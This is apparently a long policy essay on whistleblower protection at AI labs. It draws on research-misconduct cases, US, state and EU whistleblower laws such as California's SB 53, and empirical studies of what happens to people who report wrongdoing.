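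Suppose an engineer who lost a promotion to a rival reports, out of revenge, that the rival deleted failed runs from a set of results, and the logs confirm it. Users of the model face the same danger whatever the engineer's motive. The engineer should have the same protection from retaliation as anyone else, and the rival should have the same chance to reply. An investigator may reasonably consider the grudge when deciding what to check, because an angry person may leave out facts that help the other side. If the engineer hid a message in which the team agreed to discard those runs because a machine had failed, the report would be misleading and OpenAI's policy would not protect it. De Peuter and Storms note that the European code of conduct for research treats a knowingly false accusation as misconduct.

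Suppose an engineer helped write a safety summary that left out a failed test, then reported the omission two months later. The lab should protect the engineer from punishment for reporting, but it can still hold them responsible for the summary. Karolinska took a similar view of Karl-Henrik Grinnemo, who had co-authored papers he later reported. To show that it isn't retaliating, the lab should never penalize the engineer more heavily than co-authors who did as much and kept quiet. It should usually penalize the engineer less, since otherwise anyone who shares a little of the blame has good reason to say nothing. Complete immunity would go too far, because the person who planned the omission could escape punishment by reporting first. OpenAI also protects people who refuse to take part in misconduct, so an engineer there could have been protected two months earlier for refusing to leave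 out the test.

Finally, a researcher may believe that executives accepted far too much risk in a lawful release, even though the team ran every required test and the executives saw the results. The researcher deserves the same protection as someone who reports fraud, and is entitled to a serious answer from someone with the authority to change the decision, though not to get their way. The executives deserve protection too, so nobody should open a misconduct file on them just because a colleague called the release reckless. Whoever receives the report should ask whether the researcher means that the executives ignored or hid a result, or that they considered it and judged it badly, since only the first is an accusation of misconduct.

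### Whether reporting should be a duty

The 1995 edition of the National Academies' guide *On Being a Scientist* says that anyone who has witnessed misconduct has "an unmistakable obligation to act". It argues that misconduct can damage the work of everyone nearby, and that even one case can harm the reputation of scientists in general. According to Vie, the 2009 edition adds that silence can weaken science's ability to police itself, and it uses "acting" to mean reporting to the authorities under the institution's procedures. Vie also cites interviews by Satalkar and Shaw in which nearly all the researchers agreed that staying silent compromises a scientist's integrity.

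A duty to report could also help the whistleblower. A postdoc whom colleagues call a traitor could answer that the rules required the report. A duty also makes it harder for everyone in a laboratory to wait, each assuming that someone else will report.

Critics object that the Academies' advice leaves individuals to bear the consequences of reporting. Hoke reported that some people who had studied whistleblowing found the advice facile, even irresponsible. De Peuter and Storms argue that silence is justified when reporting would destroy the witness's career, and that calling such a witness immoral is itself immoral. They add that a duty to report would be unclear, because institutions disagree about which questionable practices count as misconduct. In 2000, only 29 per cent of American research organisations explicitly required staff to report fraud.

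They also cite a study of 120 misconduct cases. In 28 per cent of them, somebody had already reported the problem without success. A duty to report would have done little in those cases, because the institution had failed to act on the report it received. In Vie's survey, only 30 of the 148 cases analysed ended in clear success, so a duty to report would often have required people to take a serious risk for an uncertain benefit.

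The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Someone can believe that witnesses ought to report misconduct and also that an employer shouldn't punish them for staying silent if it hasn't made reporting safe. De Peuter and Storms argue against a formal obligation to report under current protections, so better protections would weaken their objection.

A penalty for silence would have to be extreme to change behaviour. In the earlier example, reporting a concern cost an engineer $90,000 on average. Suppose the lab discovers one silent witness in 20. An engineer who thought only about money would then report only if the penalty exceeded 20 × $90,000, or $1.8 million, which is more than the engineer's entire $1.2 million equity grant. The penalty would also discourage late reports, because someone who had hesitated for a month would have to admit breaking the rule. Reducing the cost of reporting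 would work better.

OpenAI "expects" staff to tell it about possible misconduct and "asks" them to raise safety concerns that ordinary discussion hasn't resolved, but it names no penalty for staying silent. It also expects managers to pass concerns on promptly. Of these duties, the managers' is the one a lab should make enforceable, because a manager who receives a report has authority and can pass it on without being the accuser. If managers had to pass reports on and were held accountable for any they held back, fewer warnings would be lost after someone had taken the risk of giving them.

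### Why a lab needs two routes

A lab needs much stronger evidence to blame a person than to check a danger. It should not find someone guilty of misconduct unless the evidence makes guilt more likely than not. But in the release example, it should wait three days even if the chance of a real problem is only slightly above 2 per cent. If the lab always required proof above 50 per cent before acting, it would release dangerous models while investigators gathered evidence. If it punished people whenever the chance of guilt was 2 per cent, it would punish about 49 innocent people for each guilty one. A lab therefore needs one route for reports of wrongdoing, which ends in findings about people, and another for disputed risks, which ends in decisions about models.

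The Public Health Service's definition of misconduct once included "other practices that seriously deviate" from those scientists commonly accept. Between March 1989 and December 1990, federal reviewers confirmed misconduct in 15 investigations and placed seven of their 18 findings in that category, more than in fabrication and falsification combined. The National Academies warned in 1992 that investigating disputed practices as misconduct could seriously harm individuals and push scientists towards orthodox methods. The National Academies' *On Being a Scientist* records the government's reply that nobody had been accused merely for using unorthodox methods. Most of the conduct in the category was plainly dishonest, such as inventing entries in a bibliography, so the warning was more about possible harm than documented harm. The federal definition has since dropped the category but still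 excludes honest error and differences of opinion.

The same risk exists at an AI lab. If arguing for a release could lead to a misconduct case, researchers would learn to defend their decisions in writing and avoid candid discussion. But if the lab treated every problem as a difference of opinion, someone who falsified a test could describe it as a judgement call.

Staff often can't tell whether a concern should go to an investigator or to safety experts, so they shouldn't have to choose. One reporting form can serve both. When a report says that a team skipped a test and that the model is too dangerous anyway, Compliance can send the claim about the test to an investigator and the claim about the danger to safety experts at the same time. The experts need the technical facts but not the names of the people under investigation. The whistleblower should be able to challenge how Compliance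 divides the report, since a lab could otherwise avoid an embarrassing investigation by calling fraud a safety concern.

People who question a risk need the same protection from retaliation as people who allege misconduct, including the same checks on what happens to them after they report. OpenAI bans retaliation in both cases, but its follow-up check covers only some misconduct reports. If alleging misconduct is safer than questioning a risk, a researcher worried about a release has a reason to accuse the head of research of breaking a rule. With equal protection, the researcher could describe the danger without accusing anyone.

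## Reporting outside the organisation and legal protection

An external channel is a route to a regulator, court, legislature, journalist or the public. Staff need one when the people who run the internal channel are part of the problem, or have heard a warning and done nothing. The law can make outside reporting safer in ways that an employer's policy can't. It can ban retaliation even by employers that haven't promised to refrain from it, let a court or agency order a remedy, name an outside official to receive the report, and sometimes entitle the whistleblower to a reward.

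American scientists who report misconduct may have three federal laws or rules to rely on, and only the False Claims Act offers all four.

| | Ban on retaliation | Remedy for the whistleblower | Outside recipient | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research misconduct rule | Institutions must take reasonable steps to prevent it | None specified | Office of Research Integrity | None |
| Law on employees of federal grantees | Yes | Reinstatement and back pay | Inspectors general, Congress and others | None |
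| False Claims Act | Yes | Reinstatement and double back pay | A federal court and the Justice Department | Up to 30% of the money recovered |

### The rule that never arrived

In 1993 Congress ordered the health secretary to issue regulations setting standards for preventing retaliation against people who report research misconduct, and remedies for when it happened. The statute appears in the Office of Research Integrity's *Establishment of Office*.

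Seven years later, the Department of Health and Human Services published its draft *Public Health Service Standards for the Protection of Research Misconduct Whistleblowers* (2000). The standards would have given a university and a whistleblower 30 days to settle a retaliation complaint, or up to 90 if both agreed. If they didn't settle, the university would have had to offer a hearing before an objective decision-maker, who could order reinstatement, back pay and legal fees. The draft covered students and fellows as well as employees. In 2004 the department said it had postponed the final version to keep it consistent with a new misconduct rule. The Office of Research Integrity still lists the draft as a proposal.

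The draft included a test for mixed motives, which OpenAI's definition of retaliation lacks. The whistleblower would have had to show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The university could then defend itself only with clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the same punishment without the report. Suppose an engineer gets a poor rating after making a report and missing some deadlines. The manager resented the report, but there is a 60 per cent chance that the deadlines alone would have led to the same rating. The employer would win if it only had to show that this was more likely than not. "Clear and convincing" has no fixed percentage, but it requires well over 60, so the engineer would win under the draft's test.

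The rule in force is much weaker. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General responsibilities for compliance* (2024) requires institutions to take "all reasonable and practical steps" to protect good-faith whistleblowers from retaliation. If a university fails, the eCFR's *Responsibilities of the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* allows ORI to reprimand it, monitor it closely, require corrective action, or revoke the assurance it needs to receive federal health funding. All of these measures are directed at the university. ORI might use "corrective action" to get a whistleblower reinstated, but the rule doesn't promise it. Revoking the assurance would cut off federal health funding for hundreds of researchers who had done nothing wrong, so a university can reasonably doubt that ORI would do it over one dismissed postdoc.

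A general law on federal grants and contracts gives scientists a better remedy. Under the U.S. Code's *41 USC 4712* (2025), an employee who suffers reprisal can complain to the funding agency's inspector general, who must normally investigate and send the findings to the employee, the employer and the head of the agency. The employee has three years to complain, according to the USAID Office of Inspector General's *Whistleblower Protection Laws*, and the law covers reports made to a member of Congress, a grant official or a manager responsible for dealing with misconduct. But the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Federal Contractor and Grantee Whistleblowing* warns that courts have limited enforcement against state employers. A postdoc at a state university such as Wisconsin may therefore have a weaker claim than one at a private university such as Harvard.

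These claims can also fail on their facts. In a case that the NSF Office of Inspector General (2025) closed, the National Science Foundation decided that the complainant's disclosures didn't show the kinds of wrongdoing the law covers, and that the university would have taken the same actions even if the complainant hadn't made them.

### $33.75 million for the Duke whistleblower

The False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf when someone gets federal money through false claims. The person who sues can keep part of what the government recovers. A university can be liable if it wins or keeps a grant by using fabricated data.

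Joseph Thomas, a former Duke University employee, brought such a suit over a research technician's experiments on mice. He filed it under seal in 2014, according to JURIST's *Duke agrees to $112.5 million settlement with US* (2019), so the court kept it secret at first to let the government investigate. The government left Thomas to pursue the case himself. In March 2019 Duke agreed to pay $112.5 million to settle allegations that it had used falsified or fabricated data in 30 grants. Thomas received $33.75 million of that, or 30 per cent, according to the Department of Justice's *Duke University Agrees to Pay U.S. $112.5 Million*. The settlement included no finding that Duke was liable.

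That award would make up for almost any lost career, but the Act doesn't base rewards on what the whistleblower has lost. In December 2025 the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston agreed to pay $15 million. It admitted that its researchers had spent money from six federal grants on work that led to 14 papers with misrepresented or duplicated images and data. The Department of Justice's *Dana-Farber Cancer Institute Agrees to Pay $15M to Settle Fraud Allegations* records that $2.625 million went to Sholto David. David was an outside critic, so Dana-Farber could not have fired him or denied him a promotion. According to Times Higher Education's *The British lawyer using US courts to fight research fraud*, he posted the allegations on a blog, a lawyer then suggested the case, and he sued three months after the post. He is sharing the money with his legal team.

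A postdoc who exposes fraud in a single $300,000 grant has much less to gain. If a court tripled the damages, as the Act allows, and awarded the postdoc the full 30 per cent, the reward would be $270,000 before legal costs, excluding any fixed penalties. The reward also grows with the amount of money obtained by fraud, so someone who cared only about the reward would have reason to delay reporting. While a case is under seal, other scientists may continue to rely on the false results.

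Some defendants argue that the Constitution does not allow private people to bring these suits. On 1 September 2026 a federal appeals court rejected one version of that argument and sent others back to a lower court, according to Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge but Leaves Open Questions* (2026). Similar challenges are pending in two other appeals courts, as Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* notes.

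The Act could apply to an AI lab that sold a model to a federal agency and falsely certified that it had run a required safety test. It wouldn't help an engineer worried about a model the lab sells only to private customers. If executives misled investors about the test, the engineer could report this to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties in cases worth more than $1 million.

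### When the accused sues

Laws against retaliation restrain employers, but they usually don't stop the accused from suing the whistleblower. Three behavioural scientists, Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joe Simmons, run the blog Data Colada. In 2023 they published evidence of fraud in four papers co-authored by Francesca Gino, a Harvard professor who studied dishonesty. Gino denied wrongdoing and sued Harvard and the three bloggers for $25 million (Shin, 2023, *Dishonesty expert accused of fraud sues Harvard and watchdog site*).

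In September 2024 Judge Myong Joun dismissed all of Francesca Gino's claims against the three bloggers but let part of her case against Harvard continue, according to The Harvard Crimson. The bloggers still had to pay for their defence. Joun had called the defamation claims weak, but in July 2025 he refused to make Gino pay the bloggers' legal bills because they had not shown that she sued in bad faith, according to Poets&Quants' *Francesca Gino Wins a Round in Her Continuing Courtroom Drama* (2025).

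Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025. In early November 2026 Joun ruled for the university on all eight of her claims, averting a December trial (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*). Gino has asked him to reconsider the breach of contract claim (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*). That claim is against Harvard, so her request would not revive the case against the bloggers. On 10 November the bloggers published evidence of fraud in a fifth paper that Gino had co-authored. Data Colada's *Data Falsificada #5* (2026) describes her suit against them as "now-dismissed".

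The bloggers had help that most whistleblowers lack. *Science whistleblowers need better support* (Sanders, 2023) reports that other researchers raised more than $300,000 for their defence. David Sanders, a biologist at Purdue University, was himself a defendant for five years after he reported duplicated images and plagiarism in another scientist's papers. He won without a trial, and Purdue agreed to pay his expenses at least up to that point. He warns that defendants become reluctant to discuss their findings with colleagues, because the other side can demand their messages. But Sanders could demand documents too, and he learned from them that the researchers had privately acknowledged misconduct behind an image they had defended to a journal.

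An AI lab could remove much of this risk by promising not to sue anyone over a good-faith report and to pay a whistleblower's legal costs if a colleague sues them.

### Whether the law reduces retaliation

US federal employees are a useful test of legal protection because Congress banned retaliation against them in 1978 and strengthened the ban in 1989 and 1994. *Blowing The Whistle* reports the results of two surveys of random samples of these employees, which the US Merit Systems Protection Board ran in 1992 and 2010. About 13,400 people answered the first survey and 42,000 the second.

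| | 1992 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers who said they had been identified | 53.1% | 42.5% |
| Identified whistleblowers who perceived reprisal or a threat of it | 36.9% | 36.2% |
| Identified whistleblowers who said nothing happened to them | 37.2% | 44.0% |
| People who perceived reprisal or a threat and did nothing about it | 45.2% | 26.4% |

Of every 100 people who reported wrongdoing, about 20 in 1992 and 15 in 2010 were identified and then perceived reprisal or a threat (the product of the table's first two rows). Nearly all of that improvement came from keeping more whistleblowers' names secret, since those who were identified were about as likely to perceive reprisal or threats in 2010 as in 1992.

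This doesn't prove that the law failed, since retaliation might have been worse without it. Employees had also learned more about their rights. In 1992, 79 per cent said their agency had not told them their rights if they suffered retaliation, while in 2010 only 24 per cent disagreed that their agency had educated them about their rights. People who know their rights may be quicker to recognise reprisal, which would hide a real fall in retaliation. For the same reason, it would be rash to blame the 1989 law for the increase since 1980, when the Merit Systems Protection Board found a rate of about 20 per cent.

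Managers may also have changed their methods of reprisal. Among people who perceived reprisal or a threat, the share who said they had lost a promotion rose from 18.5 to 38.9 per cent. Managers can easily present a missed promotion as an ordinary staffing decision. However, only about 400 people answered this question in 2010. Almost 9 per cent of them said their agency had fired them, which puzzled the board because the survey went only to current employees.

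Later surveys can't settle the matter because they covered 14 kinds of prohibited conduct, including discrimination and nepotism. The share of employees who had seen or experienced any of them rose from 34 per cent in 2010 to 46 per cent in 2016, according to Federal News Network's *Employees tell MSPB they’ve seen or experienced more discrimination, whistleblower retaliation*. It then fell to 29.3 per cent in 2021, according to FEDweek's *Barred Practices Much More Common in Some Agencies, Survey Finds*. Congress had strengthened whistleblower protection again in 2012, but that law is unlikely to explain both the rise and the fall. Government Executive's *Feds Reported ‘Notable Levels’ of Perceived Banned Personnel Practices in 2021* (2023) reports the board's warning that it can't use such data "to state what actually happened".

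Few federal employees who claim retaliation win their cases, according to POGO's *Caught Between Conscience and Career*, a guide for government whistleblowers. It also cites a 2018 finding by Congress's auditors that whistleblowers at the Department of Veterans Affairs were ten times as likely as other employees to face discipline within a year. Unlike most evidence on retaliation, that finding has a comparison group. But some of the whistleblowers may have reported because they already expected discipline, so reporting may not explain the whole difference.

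The board's 2010 survey also asked employees what would matter in deciding whether to report. Ninety-seven per cent said a danger to people's lives would be important, and 16 per cent said a cash award would be. People may overstate their noble motives, but the board also found that whether the agency would act mattered more to employees than fear of the consequences, so legal protection can't make up for an employer that ignores reports.

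### What AI staff may report, and to whom

In June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, signed by thirteen people, asked AI labs for four commitments. The first was not to enforce agreements that barred criticism about risks, and the second was to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. The third was to support open criticism, and the fourth was not to retaliate against anyone who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. Legislators have since written parts of the first two into law, but have mostly avoided the fourth.

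*Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for lab staff by Kodama and Chen (2026), describes the main provisions. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

| Law | Who can use it | What they can report | To whom | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing or managing critical risks | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the AI law | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and risk colleagues who can investigate or fix it | In force |
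| California's general whistleblower law | All employees | A breach of any law, including SB 53 | Government agencies, managers, and colleagues who can investigate or fix it | In force |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Managers and public bodies | In force |
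| EU whistleblowing directive | Current and former staff, applicants, contractors and others | A breach of EU law | The employer, the authorities and, in limited cases, the public | Covers the EU's AI Act from August 2026 |

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. A lab that built an equally dangerous model with fewer operations would not be covered. Labs above that threshold with annual revenue of more than $500 million must also give risk staff an anonymous internal channel and send the whistleblower monthly updates on the investigation and on what the lab has done. This is a gain for the staff it covers, because OpenAI's procedure for safety concerns sets no timetable for updates. But like OpenAI's misconduct procedure, the law sets no deadline for finishing the investigation.

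If a lab's published safety framework requires a virus evaluation before each release and a team skips it, the lab has violated SB 53, which makes the framework binding and carries fines of up to $1 million per violation. Any of the lab's California employees can report this to the attorney general, whatever their job.

If the lab runs every test it promised and executives release the model despite alarming results, they may not have broken any law. An evaluator whose job is to assess catastrophic risks can still report the danger under SB 53, but a product engineer who read the same results probably can't rely on either California law.

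SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice to thousands of people, one at a time, might hurt more than 50 of them without meeting that definition. Protection also depends on who receives the report. A memo to a manager counts, but a message to teammates who have no power to investigate does not, and neither California law lists journalists as recipients.

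The general California law also protects employees whom the employer merely believes to have reported, which OpenAI's definition of retaliation may not.

New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as similar to California's, but with companies having to report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. Staff who report a breach can probably use the state's general whistleblower law, which is not limited to risk staff and also covers dangers that break no rule. A product engineer may therefore have a right in New York that they would lack in San Francisco. But staff in New York are usually expected to try to tell a supervisor before they go to a public body, with exceptions such as when the danger is imminent and serious.

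Kodama and Chen write that from August 2026, staff with contracts under EU law can use the whistleblowing directive to enforce protection against retaliation. The European AI Office also has an online reporting tool. The directive covers breaches of law. A separate code of practice is broader and commits its signatories not to retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code, but Meta declined.

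The EU is also the only one of these jurisdictions to protect some disclosures to the public. OpenAI lists the conditions in its terms for European staff. The person must already have reported the problem without getting appropriate action in time, or must reasonably believe either that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public or that going to the authorities would lead to retaliation or the loss of evidence. Employers and authorities generally have three months to respond, so someone worried about a release next week would have to rely on the condition about imminent danger.

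### A federal law for AI whistleblowers

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and others introduced in May 2025, would close several of these gaps. It would protect employees, former employees and contractors nationwide who report a breach of federal law or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger from AI. They could complain to the Department of Labor and, if the department took too long, go to court for reinstatement and double back pay. Employers could not make them sign these rights away. Congress had still not passed such a law when Sayidali, Ganz and Koch argued for one in 2026.

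Other proposals would override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to propose a national law to replace them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so labs must follow SB 53 unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it.

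Overriding SB 53 could weaken whistleblower protection even if Congress left California's general whistleblower law in place. That law protects people who report violations of the law. If skipping a virus evaluation were no longer illegal, an employee who reported it would have no violation to cite. Any federal law that replaces state safety rules should therefore protect people who report dangers as well as violations.

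### What a whistleblower can take out

Labs have good reasons to keep some information secret. Anyone who copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can run the model without the lab's safeguards, and the lab can't get the copy back. California requires large labs to explain how they protect their weights, and signatories to the European code are expected to guard against threats from insiders. A lab can protect its weights without obstructing reports, because a regulator rarely needs the weights to find out whether a team skipped a test.

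The evidence can also be dangerous. If a virus evaluation shows that a model gives useful instructions, the transcript contains those instructions. A whistleblower who emailed the transcript to a newspaper could cause the harm they wanted to prevent.

US trade secret law allows a person to disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It doesn't allow them to give the secret to a journalist or excuse breaking into files. It may not help an evaluator who reports a dangerous but lawful release. SB 53 would still forbid the lab from punishing the evaluator or using a contract to prevent the report, but the evaluator should ask a lawyer how much technical detail to include.

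None of these laws gives staff a general right to copy documents. The safest things to take outside the organisation are facts, such as what happened, when, who knew and which files would prove it. Copying a few relevant documents that the employee already had access to, and giving them only to a lawyer or an authority, is riskier but sometimes defensible. US courts tend to consider how the employee got the documents, how relevant they were and who received them. Downloading a whole folder in case it contains something useful is much harder to defend.

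An engineer who fears that the lab will alter a file of test results can record the file's digital fingerprint, a short string of characters that a program calculates from the contents. If the lab later gives a regulator a changed version, the fingerprints won't match. The engineer only has to take this string out of the lab, not the results themselves. The fingerprint doesn't help if the lab deletes the file, so the engineer should also tell the regulator who else has a copy.

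### What a lab's policy should say about outside reports

OpenAI's policy names Congress, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the California attorney general's hotline among the outside authorities that staff may contact. But its list of misconduct includes unauthorised disclosure to third parties, leaks to the media, and taking documents outside the company's systems "unless protected by law". An engineer would need a lawyer to know what that exception covers.

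A lab should put the right to report outside in the same paragraph as its confidentiality rules, and state that the right takes priority. It should repeat this in employment contracts and exit agreements, since OpenAI's old exit agreements could have kept former staff quiet whatever its policy allowed. SB 53 protects risk staff. Without waiting for Congress, a lab can extend the same protection to every employee and contractor, in every country, who reports a safety concern to a public authority.

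The lab should not require people to report internally first. In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on retaliation covers only people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission. An employee who followed an internal-first rule could therefore be fired before gaining that protection. A lab that wants to hear concerns first can encourage internal reporting by responding quickly.

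The policy should list what staff may give an authority without permission, including dates, file names, fingerprints and the documents that directly show the problem. The lab should offer to let officials inspect weights and dangerous instructions on its premises. Staff should also be free to show confidential documents to their own lawyer.

Rules on public disclosure are the hardest to write, because a mistaken warning is difficult to withdraw and an accurate one may tell attackers about a weakness before the lab has fixed it. But a complete ban would leave staff with no one else to tell if both the lab and the regulator ignored them. A lab could adopt the EU's conditions for public disclosure for all its staff, while forbidding anyone to publish weights, weapons instructions or security flaws that attackers could still use.

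A report to a regulator may come too late, even when the law strongly protects the person who makes it. An attorney general's office is unlikely to stop a release planned for the next morning. The lab should list the outside contacts next to the name of the person at the lab who can delay a release, and tell staff they can call both on the same night.

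## Whether evidence from science applies to AI labs

Anyone who uses evidence from science to design a reporting channel for an AI lab relies on four claims:

1. Reporting misconduct in science often harms the whistleblower.
2. Features of the institution, such as a supervisor's control over a student's pay, cause much of that harm.
3. AI labs share those features.
4. Changing the channel changes what happens to whistleblowers, or to the problems they report.

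If each of the four claims independently had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 41 per cent. Many practical lessons don't depend on all four being true. For example, even if whistleblowers never come to harm, a lab should secure its test logs before it tells a team about a complaint, because otherwise it may never learn whether the team ran the test.

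Surveys record many cases of harm to scientists who reported misconduct. But researchers have rarely compared similar universities with different reporting channels, so the surveys provide little evidence about what causes the harm or what would prevent it. Studies of businesses provide some of the missing evidence.

### What happened to corporate whistleblowers

The RTI survey of 68 scientific whistleblowers had no comparison group. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) compared employees who sued under the False Claims Act between 1994 and 2012 with colleagues of the same gender and a similar age who held similar jobs at the same company. It used background checks on up to 1,168 whistleblowers. Their incomes were 7.3 to 8.6 per cent lower one, five and ten years after suing, a loss of about $5,500 to $6,500 a year. It also found no increase in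 bankruptcies and no meaningful difference in divorces.

However, the study had no data on anyone's actual pay. It used the median income of the neighbourhood where each person lived, so a whistleblower who took a pay cut and stayed in the same house would appear to have lost nothing. Some whistleblowers also won rewards, which could have helped them stay in expensive neighbourhoods. Both problems would make the loss look smaller than it was. But the matching did not cover performance at work, and some whistleblowers may have been likely to be dismissed anyway, which would make the loss from reporting look larger than it was.

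The whistleblowers' own accounts are harsher. Of 897 who had first reported the problem inside the company, 37 per cent said the company fired them and only about 20 per cent described no retaliation, though people suing their employer have a reason to emphasize retaliation. Most seem to have recovered. Dey and colleagues traced 89 careers on a professional networking site and found an average gap of 1.1 years between jobs. The next job was at least as good in 52 per cent of cases and worse in 10 per cent, and another 21 per cent of the whistleblowers became self-employed. This sample may miss people whose careers collapsed, because they might not keep a public profile.

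*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010) gives a much bleaker picture. It covers 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 27 of them to light, and ten of those employees concealed their names. Of the other 17, 14 (82 per cent) said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties.

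But this sample includes only cases where the alleged fraud became public and led to a serious shareholder lawsuit, so it leaves out any employee whose manager fixed the accounts after a quiet conversation. In 29 per cent of the cases with a named employee, that person had sued for wrongful dismissal, and Dyck and colleagues could not tell whether the company had fired these employees for reporting or they had reported in revenge for being fired.

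*Post-disclosure Survival Strategies*, a British-funded study by Kenny, Fotaki and Bushnell, reports the largest losses. It surveyed 92 whistleblowers and interviewed 58, mostly in the United States and Britain. Speaking up cost an average of £216,987 a person, including lost earnings, legal fees and health care. Of the 60 people who gave their earnings before and after speaking up, 40 earned less afterward and 11 earned more. Of the 61 who said how much time they had spent on their cases, 24 had spent more than 1,000 hours.

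Kenny and colleagues recruited only people who had left or changed their jobs because they reported wrongdoing, and found them mostly through advocacy groups. The study therefore can't show how often whistleblowers lose their jobs, but it is useful for estimating how much help those who do will need.

| Study | Who the whistleblowers were | Harm | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dey and colleagues | Up to 1,168 employees who sued under the False Claims Act | Income 7.3 to 8.6% lower | Matched colleagues |
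| Dyck and colleagues | 17 named employees who exposed large alleged frauds | 82% lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties changed | None |
| Kenny and colleagues | 92 people who left or changed jobs after reporting | Average total cost of £216,987 | None |

How researchers found their whistleblowers explains part of the disagreement. The average yearly cost in Kenny's survey was about $32,600, five times Dey and colleagues' highest estimate. About 44 per cent of the whistleblowers in Dey's lawsuits said they had been fired or had quit. If those people had averaged the same cost as Kenny's respondents and the rest had no costs, the overall average would have been about $14,000. That is still more than twice Dey's highest estimate, but Kenny's figure includes legal and medical bills, and Dey's relies on neighbourhood data.

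Reporting therefore often harms people outside science too, but the typical harm is probably smaller than famous cases suggest. A minority suffer ruinous losses. None of the three studies covers ordinary reports that a manager dealt with in a week.

### What causes the harm

Most of the evidence that institutions cause the harm comes from following individual cases. At Wisconsin, we can trace each student's loss to a cancelled grant, an unusable project or a missing supervisor. Comparisons between groups are rarer, but RTI found that severe harm was much less common among exonerated scientists with tenure than among those without it. This fits the idea that secure jobs protect people. However, these scientists had been accused of misconduct, rather than reporting it, and tenured scientists also have longer records and more powerful friends, which could also explain the difference.

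Evidence from business allows a more direct comparison by rank. Dey and colleagues found that reported retaliation by companies varied little with the whistleblower's seniority, but rank-and-file employees bore most of the financial losses. This suggests that the harm depends on what people have to fall back on as well as on how their employer treats them. Seniority isn't reliable protection, though. The 89 careers included only six senior managers, and none of them found a next job as good as the last.

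Reporting internally might also increase the risk of retaliation, but the evidence for this is incomplete. AIWI warns that it may, citing research by Kohn and others which found that people who reported internally accounted for over 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure can't show a higher risk unless we also know how many people report internally. If 90 per cent of whistleblowers go to their employer first and this group brings 90 per cent of retaliation cases, reporting internally is no riskier than reporting externally. Most whistleblowers do seem to report internally first. According to AIWI, three-quarters of those who received awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission, as reported in 2021, had first tried to raise the problem within their organisation.

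How the employer responds probably matters more. In 60 per cent of the allegations Dey and colleagues studied, whistleblowers said the company had ignored them. The company opened an investigation in only 6 per cent. These figures come from people who went on to sue, so they leave out companies that listened. But they suggest how an ordinary complaint can turn into a lawsuit that sets the company and the employee against each other for years.

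### How AI labs differ from universities

The most damaging problem for whistleblowers in universities is that the people they report, or those people's allies, often control things the whistleblowers need. AI labs share this problem, but the details differ in ways that change the risk.

| Feature | In a university | In an AI lab | Risk at the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job security | Tenure for some, short contracts or student status for others | Mostly employment at will in the US | Higher than for tenured staff |
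| Other jobs | Few posts, and references matter greatly | Strong demand for technical staff | Lower for most engineers |
| Pay at stake | Salary or stipend | Salary and unvested equity | Higher |
| Evidence | Often in a published paper | Mostly confidential | Higher |
| Pressure to hurry | Competition to publish and win grants | Competition to release models | Higher before a release |
| What people report | Usually past conduct | Often future harm | Lower in some ways and higher in others |

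A university usually needs to show a good reason before it dismisses a tenured professor. An engineer employed at will lacks that protection and is closer to a postdoc on a short contract. AIWI says at-will terms typically preserve management's discretion, so a promise in a whistleblowing policy may not be enforceable in court. A student has more to lose in one respect, because an engineer who leaves keeps the qualifications they already had.

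The job market makes reporting safer, but not equally for everyone. A researcher who trained a well-known model may have several offers within weeks, while a specialist in reviewing products for risk may not. Transformer cites reports that Meta's layoffs in October 2025 fell particularly heavily on safety and privacy staff, including people who reviewed projects for potential risks. Layoffs like these also make retaliation harder to spot, because a manager can add the name of someone who reported misconduct to a long list.

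Employers in a small industry can also blacklist a whistleblower. Of the 77 people who answered Kenny and colleagues' question about blacklisting, 71 per cent said they had been blacklisted in their industry. That figure is too high for whistleblowers in general, because of how the researchers found respondents. But only a handful of companies train the most advanced AI models, so executives could warn all of them about a whistleblower with a few phone calls.

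Secrecy makes reporting riskier. An engineer who shows an outside expert a test result may break a confidentiality agreement, which gives the lab a reason to dismiss them that is unrelated to the concern. They also can't easily prove to a new employer that they were right. Labs do have one advantage over universities, which is that their computers record much of what staff do. An investigator who can see the logs may settle in an hour what would take weeks to reconstruct from a paper notebook.

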